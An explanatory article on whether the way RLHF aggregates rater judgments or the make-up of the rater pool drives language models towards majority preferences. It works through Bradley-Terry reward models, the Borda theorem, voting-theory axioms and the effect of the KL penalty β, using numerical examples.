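# Does preference aggregation or the make-up of the rater pool cause AI models to favour majority preferences?

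## What is the dispute about, and how do raters' judgments reach a model?

Preference tuning is a stage in making AI chatbots. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers show people pairs of answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people picked. These people are called raters, though many papers call them annotators or labellers. Tuned models often lean heavily towards majority tastes and values. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites measurements in which models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

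Researchers disagree about why AI models favour majority preferences. Suppose that 70% of a country's adults prefer a direct answer to a question and 30% prefer one that spells out the caveats. A developer recruits raters who mirror the country, so their judgments also split 70 to 30. After tuning, the model gives the direct answer every time. Some researchers attribute this to the way training combines conflicting judgments, since a more representative pool could not have helped in this example. Others attribute majority bias to the raters, because actual pools are skewed, and point to experiments in which different raters produce a different model.

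### From comparisons to a tuned model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers teach the raw text predictor to follow instructions. Second, they collect raters' comparisons of answers and use them to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a question and an answer and returns a single score. Third, the instruction-following model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being tuned the policy because they treat it as a probability distribution over answers. For a given question, it might give a direct answer 60% of the time and a cautious one 40%.

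Some information is lost before this training starts. Lambert describes an early project in which raters marked the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers kept only which answer the rater preferred. A rater with a slight preference then counts as much as one who found the other answer offensive.

To learn scores from choices, the reward model needs a formula that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

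P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 70% of the judgments favour the direct answer, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is 2.2 for a 90% majority and 0.04 for a 51% majority. The formula gives the same 0.85 whether every rater picks the direct answer 70% of the time, or 70% of raters always pick it and the rest never do.

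A reward model that fits perfectly therefore still holds a trace of the 30%, in the size of the gap. What becomes of that trace depends on policy tuning, which maximises

(average score of the policy's answers) − β × (distance between the policy and the reference model)

The reference model is the model as it stood before preference tuning. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. β (beta) sets the strength of the pull back towards the reference model, so a small β means harder optimisation of the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution: the policy's probability for each answer is proportional to

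(reference model's probability for A) × e^(r(A)/β)

If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, then with β = 1 the odds of the direct answer are 7 to 3, matching the raters' 70/30 split. With β = 0.1, the odds are 7/3 raised to the tenth power, about 4,800 to 1, so the cautious answer almost disappears. Actual training can stop short of the exact solution, so these figures indicate the direction of the effect but don't predict how a particular model will behave.

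Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the same formula to develop direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. An answer's score becomes β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the reference model's, plus a constant that cancels when two answers are compared. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, so it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, and a run that reached its ideal end point would arrive at the same 4,800 to 1. The value β = 0.1 is used in practice, for example by Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), who tuned their models with DPO in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*.

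Preference tuning is now one of several training stages. Lambert writes that leading models go through many rounds of training, including a stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. AI models also supply many of the comparisons that people used to make. According to Lambert, preference tuning mostly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. These are also the areas where people have the most room to differ.

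### Composition and aggregation

Pool composition means who the raters are and what share of the judgments each group supplies, which can differ from the group's share of the raters. For example, if the 30% who like caveats work twice as fast as everyone else, they supply 46% of the comparisons. In a representative pool, each group's share of the judgments matches its share of a stated target population. The population has to be stated because a pool that represents adults in the United States does not represent adults in Malaysia.

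The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns disagreeing judgments into one training signal and one model behaviour. Sometimes developers choose it explicitly. When ten raters judge the same pair and seven pick the direct answer, developers can record a plain win or the proportion, 0.7. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists this choice separately from the choice of raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies voting theory to model training, reports that many prominent deployments take the majority vote, which discards the 30% before the reward model trains. The rule can also be implicit, with the Bradley-Terry fit and the choice of β together determining how much influence the 30% keeps. β is part of the rule because the definition includes the model's behaviour. Xiao and colleagues argue that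 policy tuning can eliminate a minority's answer even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

The line between composition and aggregation is partly a convention, because a developer can reweight existing raters to get the same effect as recruiting a different pool. Suppose a pool has 900 raters who like direct answers and 100 who like caveats, and the target is 70 to 30. Multiplying the influence of each of the 900 on the training loss by 0.78 and the influence of each of the 100 by 3 gives the groups total weights of about 700 and 300, as if the developer had recruited in those proportions. Sana and colleagues prove a general version of this for raters selected by sortition, the lottery with demographic quotas used to fill citizens' assemblies. They show that weighting every rater by their chance of selection gives the same training objective as the average over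 all the panels the lottery could draw.

On that reasoning, weighting raters changes the composition of the pool. Coyne, however, discusses weighting by group membership under aggregation, and a developer who kept raising the minority's weight until its answers appeared might say that she had changed the aggregation rule. It is tidier to count weights on people as composition, since they serve the same purpose as recruitment, and to keep "aggregation" for whatever training does with the judgments afterwards. Weighting is still more limited than recruitment, because tripling the weight of 100 people triples the influence of their quirks without adding the opinions of 200 more, and no weight can bring in a group that has no raters.

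### What "majority-dominated" can mean

The meaning of "majority preference" seems obvious when people split 70/30 between two answers, but less so when there is a third. Suppose 100 people rank a direct answer, a cautious answer and a compromise between them. Forty rank them direct, compromise, cautious; 35 rank them cautious, compromise, direct; and 25 rank them compromise, cautious, direct.

If "majority-dominated" means that the largest group's favourite wins, the dominated model gives the direct answer, which has the most first places. If it means that the winner beats each rival by majority vote, the model gives the compromise, which beats the direct answer 60 to 40 and the cautious answer 65 to 35. The direct answer loses to both of the others. The two meanings can lead to different answers only when no answer is the favourite of more than half the people, which is common enough when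 a question has many possible answers.

Favouring majority preferences can also mean that a minority's answer appears less often than its share of people. Xiao and colleagues measure models against an ideal they call preference matching, in which a model's answers split as people's preferences do. In their example of failure, 70% of people prefer apples to oranges but the model favours apples 90% of the time, so it still answers "oranges" one time in ten. In the extreme case, preference collapse, the minority's answer has almost no probability left. Xiao and colleagues show that this can happen even when only 51% of raters prefer one answer. If tuning has no pull towards the reference model, the optimal policy gives that answer every time.

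Whether a model is at fault for expressing a view less often than people hold it depends on the question. Rafailov and colleagues remark that a misconception held by half the public should not turn up in half of a model's answers. Coyne says the answer also depends on the raters' role. If they are there to extend the developers' own judgment, disagreement among them is mostly noise and a majority vote is usually good enough. If they serve as evidence of a community's standards, developers want to know the proportion who hold each view. If they have authority as representatives of the public, majority rule is the customary way to settle a dispute, though some philosophers doubt it.

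A minority preference is a stable preference that less than half of the target population holds on a given question. The people who hold it need not form a demographic group, and most people will be in the minority on something. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that one user can be in the minority on formality, detail and communication style at once, and so get a model that matches none of those preferences.

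### The claim in three steps

The case against aggregation often arrives as a single thought, but it contains three:

- (a) Training suppresses minority preferences even when the pool is representative.
- (b) So a representative pool is not sufficient to protect them.
- (c) So the choice of raters matters less than the aggregation rule.

Step (b) follows from (a), but (c) does not follow from (b), as a little arithmetic shows. For the same population, which splits 70/30 in favour of the direct answer, we can measure a model by how far its share of direct answers is from 70%. We can then compare a winner-takes-all rule with a proportional rule for three different rater pools.

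| Pool's judgments (direct/cautious) | Winner-takes-all rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 (representative) | 100% direct, 30 points off | 70% direct, exact |
| 30/70 | 0% direct, 70 points off | 30% direct, 40 points off |
| 60/40 | 100% direct, 30 points off | 60% direct, 10 points off |

A developer who starts with the 30/70 pool and the winner-takes-all rule is 70 points off. Representative raters alone would cut the error to 30 and a proportional rule alone would cut it to 40, so the make-up of the pool matters more here. A developer who starts with the 60/40 pool and the same rule is 30 points off. Representative raters would not change that, while a proportional rule would cut the error to 10. Steps (a) and (b) are true for both developers, but (c) is true only for the second. Whether (c) holds in practice depends on how far actual pools differ from the populations they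 are meant to represent, and on how close actual training comes to winner-takes-all.

The steps therefore need different evidence. To establish (a), a study needs a rater pool whose shares are known and match the target, a question on which the minority's preference is stable rather than a result of inattention, and a tuned model that gives the minority's answer too rarely by a stated standard. Researchers must also check whether the reference model avoided that answer before any rater was involved. Arithmetic and simulation can show that suppression is possible, but measuring how much occurs in practice requires trained models. Step (b) needs no further evidence once (a) holds. For (c), researchers need to change the raters while keeping the rule fixed, and change the rule while keeping the raters fixed, using the same model and measure and changes a developer could realistically make. It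 helps if a single study does both, because the effect of each change can depend on the other.

### Who holds what

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, blame aggregation. They studied Malaysian participants' judgments but trained no model. They conclude that the problem is "not solved by sampling alone", since a diverse pool can still yield a reward model that represents only one view, which is step (b). They lean towards (c) when they call the aggregation protocol a hidden bottleneck, but they also write that the problem is "not only who is in the pool", and so accept that the pool is part of it.

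Using simulated raters, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) argue in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* that a single reward model gives a group more influence the more often it appears in the data. They present this as a fault in the design of the training objective. But how often a group appears in the data reflects the make-up of the rater pool, so by their own account a developer could change the result by changing the raters.

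Gârbacea objects to averaging itself, wants models that adapt to each user, and also notes that rating data come mostly from English-speaking, Western, educated people. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies one dataset of hate-speech labels and extends its findings to reward models only as a hypothesis for others to test.

Sana and colleagues want developers to enforce representativeness when they collect preferences instead of correcting for its absence later. They support this with experiments that change only whose judgments count. They do not defend the usual aggregation rule, and they say they are not trying to solve preference aggregation in general. They also warn that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

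## What does a Bradley-Terry reward model do when raters disagree?

A reward model's input doesn't include who made each judgment, so when two raters choose differently on the same pair, a single set of scores has to account for both choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't in the reward model's input. Hidden context includes the rater's identity, lapses of attention, facts only the rater knew, and the instructions the rater was following.

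The researchers used a public dataset from Anthropic to test the effect of instructions. Raters had been told to pick the more helpful of two answers for half of the data and the more harmless for the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and another on both together. They then tested all three on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 4% and the combined model for 25%. The mix of judgments clearly matters, but the experiment does not show what rule produces the compromise, so they proved a theorem to identify it.

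### The Borda theorem

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by how often, on average, people prefer each one to the others. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and 80% prefer A to answer C, A's Borda score is 70%. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model's fitted scores put answers in exactly the same order as their Borda scores.

The theorem holds under three conditions. Raters must give enough judgments to determine the share who prefer each answer in every pair. They must see every pair equally often. The score function must be unrestricted, so that training can change one answer's score without changing any other.

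The proof rests on what is true at the best fit, where no small change to any score would improve it. Differentiating the training loss with respect to r(A), the score of answer A, and setting the result to zero gives

sum over other answers C of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(C))) = sum over other answers C of (share of raters who prefer A to C)

The left side is the number of contests the model expects A to win, and the right side is the number it actually wins, with each contest counted as a fraction. So the fitted model gets every answer's total right, though it can be wrong about any particular pair. Now count each answer's contest with itself as half a win. The left side becomes one and the same increasing function for every answer, evaluated at that answer's score, so a higher total always goes with a higher score. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores, to guarantee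 that a best fit exists. The penalty increases with the score too, so the argument survives.)

When there are only two answers, the Borda count is a simple majority vote. With more, its result can differ from every usual definition of what the majority wants. Among the 100 people who ranked a direct answer, a cautious one and a compromise, the direct answer had the most first places but the lowest Borda score. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the compromise gets 125, the cautious answer 95 and the direct answer 80.

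The theorem also partly supports both sides of the dispute. The Borda score is an average over judgments, so each group influences it in proportion to the share of judgments it supplies, and changing the raters can change the ranking. But the rule for combining judgments stays the same whoever the raters are.

### Two answers: the Pell Grant

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to university. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. Most users are slightly better off, but low-income students lose advice they need to afford university.

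Suppose each low-income student gains 10 units of utility (a measure of how much an outcome matters to someone) from seeing the information, and each high-income student loses 1. If 20% of students are low-income, showing the information raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But only 20% of raters prefer to see it, so the fitted model gives showing it a lower score than leaving it out.

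| Low-income share of judgments | Average utility of showing the information | Fitted score for showing it, minus score for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.45 | −2.94 |
| 20% | +1.20 | −1.39 |
| 45% | +3.95 | −0.20 |
| 60% | +5.60 | +0.41 |

Showing the information gives higher average utility when low-income students exceed one in eleven, or about 9%. The fitted score for showing it is higher only when they exceed 50%. If their true share is between those figures, even a representative rater pool gives the wrong answer by the standard of average utility. Adding raters in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

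The original story, however, does not isolate the effect of aggregation, because the company's customers are richer than students in general, so its pool is skewed as well. If 20% of the customers were low-income, a representative pool would reverse the result if 60% of all students were low-income, but not if 20% were. In the second case, the company could still make the score favour the grant by over-recruiting low-income students or by multiplying the weight of their judgments by more than four. Either method would change the make-up of the pool by making it deliberately unrepresentative. The company would also have to know which students were poor, and to believe that the information mattered more to them than their share of the vote suggests.

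The conflict exists only because both groups share one score, so another solution is to include each student's income in the reward model's input. Income would then no longer be hidden context, and the model could learn a separate score for each group.

### Three answers: the colours

A reward model sides with the majority in the Pell Grant example, but it does not always do so. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in which five people rank three colours. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. If a colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another colour, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2.

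Blue is the favourite of three people out of five, and it beats both other colours by majority vote, but the reward model gives red the highest score. Solving the Bradley-Terry equations for these five people shows how this happens:

| Comparison | Share of people who prefer the first colour | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
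| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |

The model's totals match the data, as the proof requires. Red wins an average of 1.4 contests in both the data (1.00 + 0.40) and the model (0.82 + 0.58). But fitting the unanimous preference for red over green requires giving red a high score, which leads the model to predict that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when 60% actually prefer blue.

If "majority-dominated" means that the favourite of more than half the people wins, this reward model is not majority-dominated, because the minority gets its first choice. Red wins because everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank blue last. Under the Borda count, a minority answer can therefore do well if the majority finds it acceptable, but will do badly if the majority ranks it last. The make-up of the rater pool still matters. If another person with the same blue-first ranking replaced one of the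 two red fans, blue would win by 8 points to 6.

The result also depends on things that have nothing to do with how people feel about red and blue:

- Without green in the comparison, blue beats red by 3 to 2.
- If raters see a near-copy of blue, which everyone ranks just below the original, blue wins by 11 points to 9.
- If raters compare red with blue more than twice as often as they compare the other pairs, the fitted score of blue is higher.

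The last case breaks the theorem's condition that raters see every pair equally often. So the developer's choice of which answers to show raters influences the outcome, even if the raters and training method stay the same.

The Borda count also rewards misreporting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, citing the literature on voting. Suppose the two red fans really prefer blue to green. If they say so, blue wins by 8 to 7. If they instead rank blue last, red gets its 7 to 6 win. Raters who understood the system could do this, but they would need to know roughly how everyone else was voting, and most paid raters have little reason to bother.

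### Why comparisons cannot measure average utility

The Borda count gives the wrong answer in the Pell Grant example because it ignores how much the grant matters to each student. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of fitting the reward model can take this into account in general, even with unlimited comparisons.

In one version of the example, low-income students gain 10 from the information, and in another they gain only 1. The average utility of showing it is +1.2 in the first version and −0.6 in the second, so showing it is right only in the first. But the comparisons are the same, because 20% of students prefer to see the information in both versions. A method that takes only comparisons as input must therefore return the same scores for both, and one set will be wrong. Recording who made each judgment would not help, because a low-income student makes the same choice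 whether the gain is 1 or 10.

If raters could report their utility for each answer as a number, fitting scores to those numbers by least squares would recover the average exactly. The eight-point scale that Lambert describes recorded some information about how strongly raters preferred an answer. But strength of feeling is hard to compare between people, and counting it gives more influence to whoever claims to feel most strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A Bradley-Terry model's failure to track average utility is therefore a fault only if average utility is the right target, and a developer might reasonably prefer a rule that gives every rater an equal say.

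They also express the Borda score in a way that shows how it differs from average utility. An answer's score is the share of all answers that a rater likes less than this one, averaged over raters. Once an answer is a rater's favourite, liking it more strongly does not raise its score. A favourite answer gets the same top mark from a student who needs the grant to attend university as from one who finds it mildly interesting.

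A simulation shows how a reward model treats answers that divide people. Each answer has a position between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an answer's utility equals its position. From 0.8 upwards, half of the judgments give it a utility of twice its position and the other half give it zero. Average utility therefore keeps rising all the way to 1, so the contested answers are the best by that measure. The Borda score, however, peaks at about 0.9 for answers just below the 0.8 line and drops to around 0.5 above it. An ordinary reward model fitted in the simulation closely followed the Borda score rather than average utility. Because the split is even, there is no minority in this example. The divisive answers score lower because the uncontested ones win more of their comparisons.

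The fitted score does rank answers by average utility if raters' deviations from that average are independent across answers, follow the same distribution for every answer, and sometimes differ only slightly between answers. These conditions describe raters who would agree about which answer is better if they all paid attention, but who make random slips.

The Pell Grant example violates this condition. Leaving the information out has the same utility for everyone, while showing it produces a deviation of −2.2 for one group and +8.8 for the other. Disagreements about values tend to follow this pattern, because some answers divide people much more than others. Whether a reward model's scores are misleading therefore depends on whether raters disagree out of carelessness or conviction, and the comparisons alone may not be enough to tell which.

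A Bradley-Terry reward model can pick a different winner even when the majority and average utility agree. Suppose that the three blue fans get 10 from blue, 1 from red and 0 from green, while the two red fans get 2 from red, 1 from green and 0 from blue. Average utility ranks blue first, red second and green third, and a majority agrees on every pair, but the reward model ranks red first.

### Reward models that cannot score each answer freely

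The theorem assumes that training can set every score independently. Actual reward models are neural networks that must give scores to answers they have never seen, so they score answers by their features, and changing the score of one answer changes others too. To study what this does, researchers borrow tests from voting theory, which they call axioms:

- *Pareto optimality*: if every rater prefers one answer to another, it gets a higher score.
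- *Majority consistency*: if more than half of raters share a favourite, it gets the highest score.
- *Condorcet consistency*: if one answer beats each of the others by majority vote, it gets the highest score.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority votes on all the pairs fit together into a single ranking, the scores reproduce that ranking.

The Borda count fails all of these except Pareto optimality, as the colours show. It satisfies Pareto optimality because, if everyone prefers A to B, anyone who prefers B to a third answer also prefers A to that answer, so A cannot win fewer contests than B.

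Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that even Pareto optimality can fail when the score is linear, meaning a weighted sum of an answer's features. In their counterexample, with names added for the features, a reward model sees only how detailed and how courteous an answer is. Answer A has detail 2 and courtesy 1, B has 1 and 1, and C has 0 and 0. A majority of raters like detail and courtesy equally, so they rank A, B, C. The rest dislike detail and are indifferent to courtesy, so they rank C, B, A.

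The best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, with B halfway between A and C. The step from B to A is one unit of detail, while the step from C to B is one unit of detail plus one of courtesy, so the steps can be equal only if courtesy has a weight of zero. A fourth answer has slightly less detail than C but more courtesy, and the gain in courtesy is twice the loss in detail. Both groups prefer it to C, the majority because the extra courtesy outweighs the lost detail and the rest because it has less detail. The reward model counts only detail, so it scores C higher even though every rater prefers the fourth answer. In the full construction, each of the three original answers gets a near-copy, which keeps the original fit almost unchanged. Ge and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs for a broad class of training losses, including the usual one. The example also violates pairwise majority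 consistency, since a linear model could have represented the majority's ranking but the trained model did not learn it.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the problem can persist in more flexible models, where the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their explanation is that raters' disagreements keep the scores from growing without limit, so the model has to trade off accuracy on some comparisons against accuracy on others. Pairs of very different answers affect the loss most, so the model mainly fits those. A pair of near-copies hardly affects the loss, even when everyone agrees about which is better.

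This suggests changing the comparisons rather than the training method. For linear scores, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality returns if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair. Even coverage is not enough if the distances vary. Nobody has training data like this, and they suggest reweighting the comparisons only as a promising way to approach it. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, credit them with a reweighted loss that enforces both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The November 2026 version of Hollender and Kraiczy's paper proves less than that, and shows that pairwise majority consistency fails even with ideal data.

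Hollender and Kraiczy also doubt that pairwise majority consistency is desirable. If 51% of votes favour one direction and 49% another, the axiom requires the model to follow the first completely, and a two-point shift in the vote would reverse the model's preference. They suggest that for many purposes a developer would want something in between.

The Pareto failures are weak evidence about how minorities fare, because they hurt every rater, including the majority, and unanimity is rare in a large pool anyway. Hollender and Kraiczy mostly have in mind a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, as the voters. For a pool of human raters, the results mainly show that the Borda theorem is an approximation, since a real network can depart from the Borda order in ways that help nobody.

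Dong and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry model cannot fit some patterns of disagreement, and that more flexible networks make this problem worse. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, can arise even when each rater has a consistent ranking. To match it, the Bradley-Terry formula needs a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, for each of the three comparisons. Those gaps add up to about 2.08, but the gaps between any three scores must add up to zero around the cycle, so no scores can fit. The problem does not arise in a network that cannot tell some of the answers apart, but it does in a more flexible one that can. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers, the fit was often best at an intermediate level of flexibility.

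### One rater for each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about the standard method in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They point out that judgments cost money, so developers usually have only one rater judge each pair. Each pair then has a clear winner in the data, and the Borda count reduces to counting wins. An answer that beats all the others has the most wins, so the reward model gives it the highest score. They prove that, with one rater per pair, standard training satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency, and they offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice.

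The proof is sound, but "majority" here means the majority of the collected judgments. With one rater for each pair, that is whatever the rater said. If one of the five people in the colour example is chosen at random for each pair, red always beats green, but blue beats each of the others only 60% of the time. Blue gets the highest score only when it wins both of its contests, which happens in 36% of cases. Red comes first in 40%, and in the remaining 24% the three judgments form a cycle and all the colours get the same score. The axiom holds for the collected judgments in every case, even though blue is the true majority's favourite.

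The same assumption makes the method violate Pareto optimality. In a cycle, A and B have equal scores even though the only rater who compared them preferred A, which makes the recorded preference unanimous. Xiao and colleagues consider this a minor defect because no rule could satisfy the axiom when judgments are cyclic.

They propose replacing the individual judgments with one majority-vote label when several raters judge each pair. The reward model then ranks answers by the number of majority contests each one wins (the Copeland rule). This satisfies all four axioms if scores are unrestricted and every rater supplies a full ranking. Ge and colleagues prove that, for linear scores, any rule based only on majority votes fails Pareto optimality. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces loss minimisation with a system of linear constraints whose solutions all satisfy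 the four axioms.

These results look contradictory until their assumptions stand side by side:

| Source | Judgments for each pair | Score function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | True shares of a whole pool | Unrestricted | Borda order, so Pareto optimality holds and the majority axioms can fail |
| Ge and colleagues | All raters | Linear | Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency can fail |
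| Hollender and Kraiczy | All voters, with evenly spread comparisons | Linear | Pareto optimality holds, pairwise majority consistency can fail |
| Xiao and colleagues (2025) | One rater | Unrestricted | Condorcet and pairwise majority consistency hold for the recorded judgments |
| Xiao and colleagues (2025) | Majority-vote label | Unrestricted | All four axioms hold |

The Borda theorem, which treats each pair as judged by the whole pool, is probably a better guide to how real reward models treat broad kinds of answer than the assumption of Xiao and colleagues that a single rater judges each pair. Developers do collect only one judgment for most pairs, but a reward model trained on many thousands of questions learns general patterns from many raters at once, such as a tendency to prefer direct answers to cautious ones. If 70% of raters prefer directness and nothing in the questions reveals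 which rater is judging, the best general prediction is 70%, just as if the whole pool had judged each pair. A network that memorised every judgment would behave more as Xiao and colleagues describe, but it would be of little use on new questions. One caveat to relying on the Borda theorem is that networks share features between answers.

Three of the four axioms also require more deference to the majority. In the colour example, a reward model that satisfied them would pick blue, whereas the Borda count picks red, which two people prefer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that RLHF fails to respect majority preferences, and they propose a voting rule called maximal lotteries instead. Critics of majority-dominated models have the opposite complaint. Both complaints can be correct, because the Borda count departs from majority rule only when there are three or more answers. When there are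 two, all these rules put the majority's answer first, whether its share is 51% or 99%.

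## At which step of training does a minority preference get lost?

The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers can reflect how the raters split, so the tuned model may still sometimes give the answer the minority preferred. That information can be lost when developers turn judgments into labels, when they fit the reward model, or when they tune the policy. The 70/30 split between a direct answer and a cautious one illustrates what happens at each step.

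### From judgments to labels

Suppose 70% of raters prefer the direct answer, three randomly chosen raters judge each pair, and the developer records only the majority's choice. The direct answer wins unanimously 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time and by two votes to one 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time, or about 78% in total. The minority's share of the labels therefore falls from 30% to 22% before any model is trained. With eleven raters per pair, it falls to 8%, and with a very large number it falls almost to zero.

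Using more raters per pair therefore reduces the minority's share of the labels if the developer keeps only the majority's choice. A single judgment per pair preserves the 70/30 split on average, as does keeping all three judgments as separate labels.

If every label favours the direct answer, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, so the final gap depends on when training stops or how heavily the developer penalises large scores. The gap would be the same for a 70% majority as for a 95% one, and no later choice of β can restore the minority's share, because the reward model never received it.

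### From labels to scores

If a reward model trains on every individual judgment and fits them well, its score gap is 0.85, which corresponds to the original 70/30 split. If it trains on the three-rater majority labels instead, the gap is 1.29, which corresponds to a 78/22 split.

Reward models may distort preferences more in practice than an ideal fit would, because they typically overfit their comparisons, as Xiao and colleagues note in their 2024 paper on the algorithmic bias of RLHF. If each pair has only one judgment, a network that memorised the data would treat every pair as unanimous and exaggerate the gap in favour of the response its one rater chose. Xiao and colleagues stopped reward training early in their experiments to limit the problem.

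### From scores to answers

Policy tuning is the step that can turn 70/30 into something close to 100/0. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of giving answer y, ref(y) for the reference model's, and r(y) for the score. Tuning maximises

sum over answers y of π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/ref(y))]

Let w(y) stand for ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Moving the score inside the logarithm turns the same quantity into

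β × sum over answers y of π(y) × ln(w(y)/π(y))

If Z is the sum of w(y) over all answers, then w(y)/Z is a probability distribution, and the expression equals β ln Z minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from that distribution. The policy does not affect Z, and the divergence is never negative, so the best policy makes the divergence zero by matching w(y)/Z. Rafailov and colleagues gave this closed-form solution.

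For two answers A and B, Z cancels when we divide one probability by the other. If p is the share of judgments that favour A, a good reward model has r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and so

output odds of A = (reference model's odds of A) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The exponent 1/β suppresses the minority preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the same result for both RLHF and DPO, and reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. Those values raise the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table gives the output shares for a reference model that gives the two answers equal probability.

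| Share of judgments for an answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Only β = 1 preserves the raters' split. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), a fully optimised policy tends to settle on a single answer as β approaches zero, even when no answer beats all the others by majority vote.

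### When changing the raters changes the output

A developer can use the same formula to judge when recruiting different raters is worthwhile. At β = 0.1, reducing a group's share of the judgments from 55% to 45% cuts the share of outputs that give its preferred answer from 88% to 12%. Reducing the group's share from 90% to 70% triples the other side's share, but the model still gives the other side's preferred answer only about once in 4,800 outputs.

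When the rater pool is split almost evenly, a one-point change in a group's share of the pool changes its share of outputs by about 1/β points, which is ten points at β = 0.1. At the same β, when the majority makes up 70% of the pool, a one-point change shifts its share of outputs by only about a hundredth of a point. At β = 1, a group's share of outputs changes by one point for each point of pool share, whatever the split, so going from 90/10 to 70/30 raises the minority's answer from 10% of outputs to 30%.

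Experiments that swap one group of raters for another can give very different results under the same training method. If the questions divide people closely and β is small, the experimenter can expect the model to change dramatically. If most of the questions have lopsided majorities that the swap does not overturn, she may find almost no change and conclude that raters don't matter.

It also means that a representative pool helps some groups much more than others. If a skewed pool had made a true majority look like a minority, correcting the pool reverses the model's answer. A group that really is a minority gains little, because with a small β the model will still almost never give that group's preferred answer.

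### The reference model's own preferences

So far the reference model has been neutral, which real ones rarely are. Suppose 30% of raters favour an answer that the reference model already gives 90% of the time. At β = 1 the reference odds are 9 to 1 and the raters' odds are 3 to 7, so the output odds are 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9 to 1. The answer makes up 79% of the output even though 70% of raters preferred the other one. The pull towards the reference model outweighs the majority preference here, even with the right raters and a correct count of their votes.

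Lowering β to 0.1 reverses the outcome and leaves the answer with 0.2% of the output, because the raters' odds are now raised to the tenth power while the reference odds stay at 9 to 1. With this reference model, an answer needs the support of 10% of raters to reach half of the output at β = 1, and 44.5% at β = 0.1. A developer who relies on β alone therefore has to choose between a large β, which keeps the raters' proportions but also the reference model's bias, and a small β, which overrides the bias but nearly eliminates the answer that fewer raters prefer.

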